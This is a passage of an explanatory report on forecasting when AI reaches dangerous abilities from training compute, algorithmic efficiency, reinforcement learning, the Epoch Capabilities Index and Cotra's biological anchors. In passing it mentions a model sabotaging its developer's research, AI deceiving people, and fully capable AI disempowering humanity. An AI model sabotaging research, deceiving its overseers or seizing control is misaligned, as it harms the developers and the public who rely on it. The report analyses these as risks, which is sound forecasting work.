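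OpenAI's loss figures also suggest a slower rate, at least for pretraining. OpenAI moved between 0.5 and 1.9 tenfold steps from GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra, on the assumptions used earlier to convert loss into steps. Even 1.9 steps is only a 3.3-fold gain per year, including any growth in raw compute. A tenfold yearly gain would have to come largely from post-training and from data aimed at particular skills.

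An estimate of the distance to danger in raw compute therefore needs a date. An estimate made in March 2023 that the danger lay 1.7 steps away in raw compute might have been right then and badly wrong by 2026. If the estimate is in effective compute relative to 2023, the distance stays at 1.7 steps, but it is hard to work out how much of that distance today's models have covered.

### Whether the gains depend on scale

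Every row in the table assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a large one. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by training models with up to 29 million parameters and removing improvements made since 2017. Most of the improvements saved less than half the compute, and the savings barely varied with scale.

The exception was the switch from LSTMs, an older network design, to the transformer, the basis of today's language models. Epoch AI reads the results as showing that the transformer was 6 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Extrapolated to the compute of a typical notable model in 2023, the advantage is about 350-fold. Following DeepMind's advice to train on more text for a given model size adds another factor of 3.7, and this gain also grows with scale. Together, the two changes account for 88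 percent of the total gain on a logarithmic scale.

On this account, much of what looked like a steady stream of inventions came from applying two ideas in ever larger training runs. The measured rate of progress therefore depends heavily on the baseline architecture. If a developer keeps building larger modern transformers, their efficiency grows by 63 percent a year relative to LSTMs but stays at twice that of ordinary transformers.

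The weak point is the extrapolation, which goes about five orders of magnitude beyond the LSTM experiments. Scale also can't easily explain why models improved a lot in 2025, when training compute hardly grew. Ho thinks better data is a more likely cause.

If savings do grow with scale, a requirement of 10^27 FLOP falls faster than one of 10^24, and small experiments understate how fast the larger requirement falls. But efficiency would also improve more slowly if developers stopped increasing the size of their runs. Davidson thinks this slowdown would be modest, because companies probably compare their methods every few months, and scale changes little in that time. In the example above, the company calculates that its 2026 methods are 3.3 times as efficient, but at 2025's scale the gain would be 2.5 times. Over four years, those rates compound to 123-fold and 39-fold, a difference of half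 an order of magnitude.

### Better data or better algorithms

Patel and Han tried to separate the effects of better data and better model designs by pairing a design from each of several years with a public collection of training text from each year. The designs ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model from 2025, and the largest training runs used 10^19 FLOP. On a set of fairly easy benchmarks, newer data made training 12 times as efficient, and newer designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. The combined gain was about 15-fold, much less than the 44-fold gain expected from multiplying the two.

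They caution against dismissing work on model design, since much of it made large training runs possible by keeping them stable. They also suspect that careful filtering helps small models most, because a large model has the capacity for mediocre text too. Most of the collections they tested were selected from the same web archive, and filtering can improve a fixed archive only so far.

Distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, can save much more compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the abilities of the larger model BERT with 3 percent of its training compute. But distillation helps people match an existing ability rather than reach a new one. Estimates of when a dangerous ability will first appear should therefore exclude most of this saving, but estimates of when that ability will become cheap to reproduce should include it.

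### Whether one number can hold both

Redwood Research combines a 4.5-fold yearly gain in efficiency with 3.5-fold growth in raw compute to get 16-fold yearly growth in effective compute, or 1.2 orders of magnitude. Greenblatt admits that this convenient summary leaves out a good deal. Recent methods have brought huge gains in mathematics and competitive programming that seem to carry over only partly to other work. Training exercises that a company pays people to write also don't act as a multiplier on its compute. The company accumulates them by spending money, and a rival can't reproduce them by learning a few clever ideas.

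Efficiency gains can also overlap. When Gundlach and colleagues combined all the improvements they had tested, including the transformer, the total gain was 7.9-fold, less than the 21.7-fold they would get by multiplying the separate gains. In image recognition, Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* found that the estimated pace of progress could also vary about tenfold depending on how difficult a performance target researchers chose.

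Effective compute describes a model's general ability better than it predicts a particular dangerous capability. A company that spent a year improving its programming data might improve its model's ability to write exploits as much as a tenfold increase in compute would, but barely improve its ability to troubleshoot laboratory work.

### AI systems that improve the methods

IT之家 reports that Sam McCandlish, who made Anthropic's compute disclosure, expects progress to accelerate as AI does more of the algorithmic research, even if training runs hardly grow.

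The most detailed evidence on this is in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over 11 weeks, a small team reviewed the company's performance data, training compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast (interval roughly 1.3 to 3 times) as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimate falls to 1.4 times when the calculation includes other companies' models. The team was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted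 most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that AI accounts for less than half of that acceleration. Researchers who produce ideas faster need more compute to test them, so a company that speeds up its researchers has good reason to buy more compute too, and the extra experiments explain part of the faster progress. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the LessWrong user nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic may have got the same one-time boost as OpenAI, only later. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. If this explanation is right, Anthropic's pace should now hold steady, whereas AI-driven research should make it rise again.

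The dispute has so far made a moderate difference to the worked example. If the halving time had dropped from eight months to four in October 2025, the compute requirement in December 2026 would be about 6 × 10^24 FLOP instead of 2 × 10^25. Two more years at the faster pace would widen that gap by another factor of eight.

The gap could become far larger if algorithmic progress sped up further algorithmic progress. In the usual model, progress accelerates without any extra hardware if doubling the total research effort more than doubles efficiency. Ho thinks that faster software progress than earlier studies assumed makes this more likely, but that scale-dependent gains make it less likely because they need larger training runs. On balance, Ho expects compute to be a strong constraint, but still gives about a 15 percent chance that automated research would bring five orders of magnitude of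 software progress in a year, which would raise effective compute 100,000-fold with almost no change in raw compute.

### Who reaches an ability, and when

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe two effects of more efficient algorithms and cheaper chips. A developer with a fixed budget can train a better model each year (the performance effect). A given level of performance also costs less each year, so more developers can afford it (the access effect).

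Because of the performance effect, the largest developers usually reach new abilities first, including dangerous ones, and they need fewer tenfold increases in raw compute than a calculation based on old methods would suggest. For a danger that can arise inside a leading company, such as a model that sabotages its developer's research, the relevant figure is how much raw compute the first developer needs to reach the ability.

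For misuse, the access effect may matter more. Suppose a leading developer first reaches a dangerous ability with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, one step beyond GPT-4. If the requirement then halves every eight months, a developer limited to 10^25 FLOP can match it after about 35 months, and one limited to 10^24 after about 61. If efficiency instead improves tenfold a year, these times fall to about 16 and 28 months. Chips are also getting cheaper, and Pilz and colleagues cite computation per dollar doubling about every two years. Combined with the eight-month halving, this cuts the cost of the same performance to a quarter each year, so matching a $100 million training run would cost about $1.6 million three years later.

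The delay gives governments and leading developers time to prepare defences, and the developers' better models can help build them. This works only if somebody notices the danger early, but testers may miss an ability until many people have access to it. Some abilities also favour the attacker. For example, even a very good protein model might not find a cure for a toxin that someone designed with a weaker one.

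Specialised models could be dangerous with far less training compute. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took only about 10^20 FLOP to train, less than a hundred-thousandth of the compute used for GPT-4. Pilz and colleagues think that similar tools could play a crucial role in developing biological weapons.

These figures are also based on the assumption that all developers have the same methods and use only models they trained themselves. But leading companies keep many methods secret, and if the best methods save little compute in small runs, a small developer will catch up later than estimated. Distillation can shorten the delay, and a developer that publishes a dangerous model's parameters spares everyone else the cost of training one.

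## Gains from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

Developers can also make a model more capable after pretraining. The main methods are reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, longer reasoning before an answer, access to tools, and teams of agents that divide the work. None of these methods needs a larger pretraining run, so an estimate of danger based only on pretraining compute or loss will miss these gains.

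### What each method costs and adds

OpenAI trained GPT-4 with reinforcement learning that rewarded answers people were likely to prefer, while the newer kind rewards correct answers. The model writes many attempts at a problem, such as a mathematics question with a known answer or a program that has to pass a set of tests. A checker scores each attempt, and the training program adjusts the model's parameters to make the steps in successful attempts more likely. Since the model isn't imitating human text, it can learn methods that nobody has written down.

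Reinforcement learning requires compute to generate the attempts and work to build the exercises. Anthropic runs thousands of these training environments, according to 机器之心. The method also yields little information per operation. In pretraining, a model learns something from every token, but at the end of a long exercise it may learn only whether it succeeded. For tasks that take about a million tokens, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that reinforcement learning yields about a millionth as much information per FLOP as pretraining.

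Longer reasoning requires no extra training compute, but it increases the compute needed for every answer. A model with 100 billion active parameters performs about 2 × 10^11 FLOP for each token it writes, so a 1,000-token answer takes 2 × 10^14 FLOP and a 30,000-token answer takes 6 × 10^15. Even the longer answer uses little compute compared with training, since it would take about 1.7 billion of them to match a training run of 10^25 FLOP. The thirtyfold increase is significant for a company that serves hundreds of millions of people, but it may not matter to someone with a single important problem.

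Tools can do the parts of a task that a model does badly. In an early example, researchers fine-tuned Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, to use a calculator, a calendar and a search engine. It then beat GPT-3, which is 26 times as large, on tests of factual knowledge, arithmetic and dates.

One agent can split a job into parts and pass them to other copies of the same model, or many copies can each try the whole problem. If each attempt has a 5 percent chance of success and the attempts are independent, 100 of them have a 99.4 percent chance of producing at least one success. Repeated attempts help only if somebody can tell which one worked. An attacker can test an exploit on a copy of the target, but has no quick test for a new pathogen. OpenAI used about 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem, which shows how far a developer can take this approach without training a new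 model.

### Gains expressed as training compute

Before reasoning models appeared, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, compared such different methods by estimating how much more training compute a plain model would need to get the same score. If a model trained with C FLOP does as well with the new method as a plain model trained with C′ FLOP, the compute-equivalent gain is C′/C. A gain of 10 is equivalent to a tenfold increase in training compute, at least on that test.

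They ran no experiments of their own, and took the scores from other researchers' papers. The table shows some of their estimates.

| Method | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of each answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using a calculator, search engine and other tools (Toolformer) | More than 20 on facts, arithmetic and dates | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Reasoning step by step | More than 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times |
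| Picking the best of 100 answers with a trained verifier | More than 26 on a mathematics benchmark | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Agents that share out subtasks and learn from errors | More than 10 on a programming benchmark | None | 80 times |
| Fine-tuning on cleaned technical text, then taking a majority vote | More than 2,000 on two mathematics benchmarks, more than 6 on two broader ones | 10% | More than 64 times and more than 16 times |

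Most of the methods examined produced gains of more than fivefold (0.7 tenfold steps), and many produced gains of more than 20-fold (1.3 steps). Many of the figures are lower bounds, because the papers showed only that an improved model had beaten some larger one. The size of a gain can also depend heavily on the test. The model in the last row matches one trained with 2,000 times the compute, but only at mathematics.

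Davidson and colleagues concluded that, because many people can afford to improve a finished model, a developer should put protections in place somewhat before the model reaches a dangerous level. They called this margin a safety buffer.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

To measure a compute-equivalent gain, researchers need models without the improvement that perform as well as the improved one, and for the best reasoning models there may be none. They can instead compare abilities directly, but a single benchmark is useful only while models get part of it wrong. WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, would not show that OpenAI's o3 is better than o1, because both would get almost everything right.

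The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines 41 benchmarks into one score, according to Epoch AI. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* and assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

C_m is the ability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b determines how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. The function σ converts any number into a score between 0 and 100 percent. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent. If the expression in brackets equals 1, the model scores 73 percent, and if it equals 2, 88 percent. A fitting program looks for the values of C_m, D_b and α_b that best reproduce the known scores. The original paper used 1,324 scores from 179 models. This method can compare two models that never took the same test, because other models took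 both tests.

The index's scale is arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixes it by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. When it launched the index, Epoch AI found that an increase of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon.

One number can't describe a model completely. Claude models did better on a programming benchmark than their general ability predicted, and worse on a test with images. The Effective Altruism Forum post *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* compares the index to IQ because the size of each point depends on the statistical model. A rise from 140 to 150 may not reflect the same increase in real ability as a rise from 130 to 140.

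### Equal loss and unequal ability

In December 2026, Kaplan compared pretraining loss with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. The table gives the figures 机器之心 reported and adds Epoch AI's public scores. Loss is comparable only between models from the same company.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's internal ECI | Public ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128 |
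| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 0.279 | 130 | 130 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024, also called 3.6) | 0.279 | 132.9 | 134 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 | 142 |

On Anthropic's index, o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o. At 5 points per doubling, its time horizon is about 21 times as long. GPT-4.5, despite its clearly lower loss, scores only 10 points higher than GPT-4o, a fourfold increase in time horizon. Kaplan was arguing against OpenAI's proposal to limit loss, so he had a reason to choose striking examples. But Epoch AI's public scores rank the four OpenAI models in the same order, with similar gaps between them.

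Loss doesn't reflect these gains because developers measure it before reinforcement learning begins. Reasoning before an answer doesn't reduce loss either, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026).

Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that Kaplan concludes loss tends to set a lower bound on ability but no upper bound. A company that reaches a new low in loss can expect at least a certain general ability after ordinary post-training, but it can't conclude from a high loss that a model is safe. Anyone who judged o3 by loss alone in April 2025 would have thought it about as capable as GPT-4o, a model from the year before.

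The lower bound is loose. An unreleased Anthropic model from August 2026 had a loss of 0.238 and scored 175.8 on the company's index. Opus 5.5, released the next month, had a higher loss of 0.243 but scored 177.4.

### The acceleration of 2024

Epoch AI found that progress sped up around the time developers adopted the new methods, as expected if those methods add so much. The best ECI score began rising about 90 percent faster in April 2024, and the growth of METR's time horizon sped up by 40 percent in October 2024. OpenAI didn't preview its first reasoning model, o1, until September 2024, five months after the ECI speedup began. Reasoning models therefore can't fully explain that speedup unless its estimated date is off by several months, which is quite possible because the trend is fitted to so few models.

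Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined the question more carefully by fitting eight kinds of curve to four measures of ability and checking how well each predicted later results not used in the fit. On three measures (the ECI, the time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks), separate straight lines for ordinary models and reasoning models described the data best. Reasoning models started with a one-time jump and then improved two to three times as fast as ordinary models.

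The fourth measure, based on a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts to submit working code for each problem and can't use outside tools. Recent reinforcement learning has not focused on that kind of work, which may be why the pace didn't change. A modest change could also have gone unnoticed, because only about a year of the data came from before reasoning models.

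The three measures that accelerated consist largely of mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers. Epoch AI warns that other abilities may not have improved as much. The Effective Altruism Forum post adds that researchers design benchmarks around what current models can nearly do, so the ECI and the time horizon may share the same measurement error, which would make their agreement weaker evidence than it appears.

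Reinforcement learning will probably improve some dangerous abilities sooner than others. A program can check within seconds whether an exploit works, so reinforcement learning can improve hacking directly. Laboratory work takes days and uses up materials, so a developer can't run it a million times. A model that has gained 20 ECI points from reinforcement learning may therefore have moved much closer to the thresholds for cyberattacks than to those for biological weapons.

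### The argument that cheap gains will end

Toby Ord expects gains from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning to become very expensive. His argument starts from charts that OpenAI published with o1 and o3. On AIME, an American school mathematics competition, about 100 times as much reasoning raised the score from 20 to 80 percent. Ord estimates in *How Well Does RL Scale?* that the same improvement would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning.

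Ord then compares both with pretraining, though he calls the comparison an educated guess. Earlier research suggests that 1,000 times as much reasoning is worth about as much as 100 times the pretraining compute, the usual difference between one GPT generation and the next. Matching that gain would take a million times as much reinforcement learning. On these figures, a tenfold increase in pretraining compute is worth about 32 times as much reasoning or 1,000 times as much reinforcement learning. The first reasoning models wrote about 30 times as much before answering, a gain worth roughly one tenfold increase in pretraining compute.

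At first, developers used so little reinforcement learning that they could scale it up with little increase in total training compute. Raising it from 1 to 10 percent of pretraining compute increases the total by only 9 percent. But once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5, and each one after that multiplies it by almost ten. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had reached parity in July 2025. In October 2025, Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably not far behind, and that one more tenfold increase would be "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling".

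If half of Grok 4's estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP went into reinforcement learning, a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning compute would take 2.5 × 10^32 FLOP, about seven orders of magnitude more than GPT-4's training compute. Developers would then have to rely on longer reasoning, which requires more compute for every answer.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* accepts part of this. If a model can solve a task by reasoning longer, that is often cheaper than more reinforcement learning. But training can also let a model solve tasks that no amount of reasoning would have solved before. The evidence on how reinforcement learning scales is thin because it comes mainly from one company's charts and one kind of test. The methods have also probably become more efficient since o1 and o3.

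The cost of an answer also falls quickly. *The Epoch Brief* reports that the price of a given level of performance is dropping faster than for any other transformative technology in history, and Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that it falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a 30-fold increase in cost would be offset in 16 months.

The cost of long reasoning limits catastrophic attacks less than it limits ordinary business, because a company has to pay for it in billions of answers, while a group planning one attack pays only for the answers it needs.

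### What happened in 2026

Ord's forecast implies that ability should have risen more slowly from about the end of 2025, unless something else improved. The next table compares OpenAI's progress in three periods, using Epoch AI's scores and OpenAI's loss figures. GPT-6 Astra's score of 166 comes from Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

| Period | Models | Change in loss | Change in public ECI | ECI points per year |
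|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 to April 2025 | GPT-4o to o3 | 0.904 to 0.902 | 128 to 147 | 20 |
| April to December 2025 | o3 to GPT-5.2 | 0.902 to 0.888 | 147 to 152 | 8 |
| December 2025 to September 2026 | GPT-5.2 to GPT-6 Astra | 0.888 to 0.783 | 152 to 166 | 19 |

This fits Ord's argument surprisingly well. Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning brought a large gain in the first period, then a smaller one. Progress sped up again when OpenAI's pretraining improved. Don't Worry About the Vase interprets the loss figures similarly. It credits post-training and reasoning with nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025, and notes that pretraining began to contribute again with GPT-5.3.

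But the scores are too uncertain to settle the matter. Epoch AI's intervals for o3 and GPT-5.2 almost touch, and the rate in the second period could have been anywhere from about zero to 20 points a year. Scores also change between publications. Lee gives Claude Fable 5.1 164, while *The Epoch Brief* gives it 166.

Anthropic's figures, by contrast, show that large improvements with little change in loss were still possible in the second half of 2026. Between Fable 5 in June and Fable 5.1 in August, loss fell only from 0.250 to 0.248, but the score on the company's internal index rose from 169.9 to 174.6. This 4.7-point gain took two months and was nearly half the gain from Claude 3.5 to 3.7 Sonnet, which took eight. Fable 5.2 also scored 3.6 points higher than the unreleased August model, although their losses differed by only 0.001. Anthropic did not disclose how much reinforcement learning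 or reasoning these models used, so the gains may have come from better training exercises, more compute or longer answers.

Models with published parameters give a steadier estimate. In Ivanov's data from January 2025 to July 2026, their scores at a fixed loss rose by 6.9 ECI points a year (95 percent interval 4.8 to 9.0). That is close to OpenAI's rate in the second period. If the time horizon doubles every 5 points, it grows about 2.6-fold a year at this rate. Some of these models' developers may have trained them on the outputs of stronger models, which the leading companies can't do. Ivanov is also unsure whether the rate would hold if a limit on loss led companies to put all their effort into post-training.

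These results suggest that gains slow after the first jump, but not that they stop. Even if loss stopped falling, a model improving by 7 points a year would go from GPT-5.2's score to GPT-6 Astra's in two years.

Higher scores don't always mean that a model can do a whole job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard that Epoch AI expects of an employee, including the two with the highest ECI scores. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that models' ability on work closer to AI research was still rising quickly and getting harder to measure.

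## Estimates that put the danger many orders of magnitude away, or out of reach of scaling

Several researchers have estimated how much training compute is needed for AI that can do whole jobs and, eventually, nearly all cognitive work. Their central estimates are roughly seven to eleven orders of magnitude above GPT-4's training compute. Others doubt that any amount of compute would be enough without new ideas.

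Most of these calculations concern transformative AI, AI that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. That requires much more capability than helping a novice make a known weapon, which a model could do while still being useless for most jobs. The estimates are therefore most relevant to catastrophes in which AI takes over or replaces human researchers.

They also count effective compute, measured against the methods of either 2020 or 2023.

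### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, wrote the best-known estimate of this kind. She started from the human brain, which proves that general intelligence is possible, and asked how much computation had gone into producing it and when a developer could afford that much. As Epoch AI explains in a guide to her 200-page draft, the brain's "training" can be counted in several ways, which Cotra called biological anchors, and she gave each one a weight.

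| Anchor | What it counts | Central estimate (FLOP, 2020 methods) | Weight | Tenfold steps beyond GPT-4's raw compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% | 2.7 |
| Neural network, short horizon | Training a brain-sized network on tasks of 1 second to 17 minutes | 10^32 | 15% | 6.7 |
| Genome | Training a network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% | 7.7 |
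| Neural network, medium horizon | The brain-sized network on tasks of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% | 9.2 |
| Neural network, long horizon | The brain-sized network on tasks of 12 days to 32 years | 10^37 | 20% | 11.7 |
| Evolution | All computation by nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% | 15.7 |

Cotra kept the remaining 10 percent for the possibility that every anchor was far too low.

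The evolution anchor treats natural selection as an enormous search for a good brain. Cotra assumed that about 10^21 of our ancestors were alive at any one time and that the average one had the computing power of a nematode worm. At the other extreme, the lifetime anchor assumes an AI system can learn as efficiently as a child. Cotra gave it little weight because engineers rarely match nature's efficiency, and because it implied a substantial chance that models built by 2020 would already have been transformative.

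The three neural network anchors have the most weight, 65 percent in all. They assume that a transformative model would do about as much computation as the brain for each "subjective second", the time in which it processes as much data as a person does in a second. For reading, that is three or four words. The calculation is then:

training compute = computation per subjective second × number of data points × subjective seconds per data point

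Cotra based the number of parameters on the ratio of parameters to computation in existing networks, and used scaling laws to estimate how many data points a network of that size needs. Her largest source of uncertainty was the last factor, the effective horizon length, which is roughly how long a model must work before anyone can tell whether a small change has made it better or worse. A training program can grade a text predictor after every token, but a model learning to run a research project might have to work for weeks before its results are worth grading. Each thousandfold increase in the horizon raises the central estimate about 300-fold.

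Anchors below the medium-horizon one have 30 percent of the weight, and those above it, with the reserve, have 40 percent. The median of the whole distribution is therefore close to 3 × 10^34 FLOP, about nine orders of magnitude beyond GPT-4. The gap is closer to eight after allowing for the better methods OpenAI already had when it trained GPT-4. But the median means little by itself, because the central estimates alone differ by 13 orders of magnitude and the full distribution covers more than 20.

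To turn compute estimates into dates, Cotra assumed that the price of computation would halve every two and a half years and that the efficiency of algorithms would double every two to three years. She also assumed that spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1 percent of the largest economy's GDP. She estimated about an 8 percent chance of transformative AI before 2030 and 47 percent before 2050. When she shared the *Draft report on AI timelines*, she warned that the specific numbers were "very much in flux".

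### How the forecast aged

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) raised her probabilities to 15 percent by 2030, 35 percent by 2036 and 60 percent by 2050. The main reason was that she now thought automating most of AI research would be enough, because AI could then quickly produce the systems that automate everything else. Short-horizon training also looked more plausible because code gives fast feedback. Moving from the medium-horizon anchor to the short-horizon one cuts the compute requirement by about two and a half orders of magnitude, without any change in the facts about brains or computers.

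DeepMind's Chinchilla result raised Cotra's estimate of the compute required, even though it revealed a more efficient way to train. Her report had fixed the model's size by comparison with the brain and assumed that the data a model needs grows with the number of parameters to the power of 0.8, while Chinchilla implied that the two grow in proportion. In the discussion under *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, one reader objected that a brain can't easily double its experience, since that would mean living twice as long. A network might therefore reach human ability with far fewer parameters than the brain comparison suggests, if developers give it more data.

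Another reader of the report feared that text would run out. The report's median transformative model would need 22 trillion data points, and one estimate put the public supply of text at 3.2 trillion tokens. Two years later, Meta trained Llama 3.1-405B on 15.6 trillion tokens, almost five times that estimate.

The 2026 retrospective *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, finds that Cotra got many things right but put the date about twenty years too late. Scaling continued to work, and her estimates of spending and the price of computation were close. Her main mistake was expecting algorithms to become about 30 percent more efficient each year, when the later estimate was 200 percent. She had relied mostly on one study of image classifiers, adjusted its result towards slower progress, and admitted that she had spent less time on this input than on any other. Together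 with smaller errors, this led her to forecast that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year, compared with 10.7-fold in Epoch AI's data.

Training GPT-3 in 2020 took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, eleven orders of magnitude below the medium-horizon anchor. Effective compute would grow by that much in about 20 years at 3.6-fold growth a year, but in less than 11 years at 10.7-fold. With the corrected rates, a later version of the model gives a date of 2030 for AI that can do all cognitive work.

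That date depends on raw compute continuing to grow 3.6-fold a year, and Anthropic's disclosure about its 2026 models makes that growth harder to assume. If Claude Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train, as Nesov assumes, and efficiency has improved 2.8-fold a year since mid-2020, its effective compute is about 1.4 × 10^29 FLOP in 2020 terms, more than five orders of magnitude below the medium-horizon anchor. If efficiency has instead improved tenfold a year, counting post-training gains, the gap is two orders of magnitude. The forecast therefore depends as much on estimates of algorithmic progress now as it did in 2020.

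The retrospective also reviews two early objections. Eliezer Yudkowsky distrusted the anchors and expected some new approach to make the calculation irrelevant. No such approach had appeared by 2026, though he was right that AI would probably arrive before the 2050s. The blogger nostalgebraist argued that the elaborate model depended on one or two assumptions, chiefly that computers would keep getting cheaper. He mentioned only in passing that the evidence on algorithms was thin, but the assumption about algorithms turned out to matter most.

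Measurements have also narrowed the range of horizons. The retrospective rules out an anchor based on tasks of a few seconds, since models already complete tasks that take people hours. It considers an anchor based on tasks of years unlikely, because people can divide most long projects into shorter ones. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) uses METR's measured time horizons, rather than estimates based on the brain, to set the effective compute required for an "automated coder", an AI so good that a company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI for programming.

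### The gap between partial and full automation

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, built on Cotra's work and asked how quickly AI would go from readily performing 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to readily performing all of them. "Readily" means that businesses could profitably put the AI to use within a year if they made it a priority. He estimated that AI at the 20 percent level could add about $10 trillion a year to the world economy, and he thought that AI at the 100 percent level could very likely disempower humanity permanently if it wanted to.

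His best guess was that full automation would take 10^36 FLOP with 2020 methods and 20 percent automation would take 10^32. These figures are 10.7 and 6.7 orders of magnitude above GPT-4's raw compute. They are four orders of magnitude apart, but he considered any gap from one to eight plausible.

He had several weak sources of evidence for the size of the gap:

- GPT-3's training run was about 300 times the size of GPT-2's by his figures. He guessed that crossing the gap might take two improvements as large as the one between those models, which is about five steps.
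- In people, a 10 percent larger brain goes with about 5 more IQ points. Extended very boldly, a brain ten times as large would gain about 120 points, which seems enough to cross the gap. If a model ten times as large needs 100 times the training compute, the gap is about two steps.
- If short tasks are enough to train a model for 20 percent of the work, but the rest requires training on tasks that take a month, the gap is more than five steps.
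- It often takes so much reorganisation to automate part of a job that an AI able to do it without much fuss may be nearly able to do the whole job. This suggests a smaller gap.

The brain comparison is particularly shaky because AI systems have very different strengths from people and can automate many tasks while remaining hopeless at others. Davidson knew this and used the comparison only to lower the estimate that language models alone would have given.

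He then calculated how fast developers would cross the gap. Effective compute in the largest run is the product of algorithmic efficiency, computation per dollar and dollars spent, so their growth rates add. In a simple version with only human effort, four steps take about eight years. In his full economic model, delays and bottlenecks lengthen this to 12 years. It then falls to five when AI does a growing share of the research on chips and algorithms. When he varied all the inputs together, the median was three years, with a tenth of the simulations below 0.8 years and a tenth above 12.5.

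Once AI can do a fifth of cognitive work, full automation could be only about three years away, even if it takes 10,000 times as much compute. The median date for full automation was 2043, ten years earlier than in Cotra's model with the same range of training requirements.

Davidson left data out of the model and assumed that some amount of compute would have been sufficient with 2020 methods. The framework also can't predict when an AI will become good at deception or aware of its situation, and dangerous abilities like these might appear at any point along the way.

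One of Davidson's assumptions may soon be testable. He thought 20 percent automation would require about 10^32 effective FLOP, and that 10^27, about 300 times the largest run he had in view, would not be enough. The calculation for Fable 5.0 gives a figure well above 10^27, somewhere between three orders of magnitude below 10^32 and slightly above it. If the faster estimates of algorithmic progress are right, AI should already be able to take over around a fifth of cognitive work after a year of adaptation. The poor results Hong found on Epoch AI's own tasks suggest that it can't, or at least not easily. If so, either those estimates are too high or Davidson's requirement is too low.

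### How long a model can pass for a scientist

In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) based their estimate on the scaling law rather than on the brain. Their method, which Epoch AI calls the Direct Approach, calculates how much text a model could write before a judge could tell that the author wasn't human. If the judge still can't tell after reading a text as long as a scientific paper, Barnett and Besiroglu assume that the model is at least as competent as a scientist.

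If E in the scaling law is the true unpredictability of human text, then the reducible loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between human text and the model's predictions. It measures how much evidence an average token gives about whether a human or the model wrote it.

Imagine an ideal judge who knows both sets of probabilities exactly and starts with even odds. After each token, the judge multiplies the odds by the ratio of the two probabilities for that token. In logarithms, the judge adds a small amount of evidence each time, and the average amount is the KL divergence. To be 90 percent confident, the judge needs odds of 9 to 1, or 2.2 in natural logarithms. Since the judge ends up on the wrong side one time in ten, the average evidence at the moment of decision is 0.9 × 2.2 − 0.1 × 2.2, or about 1.76. The expected length of text is therefore:

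tokens before detection ≈ 1.76 × slowdown ÷ reducible loss

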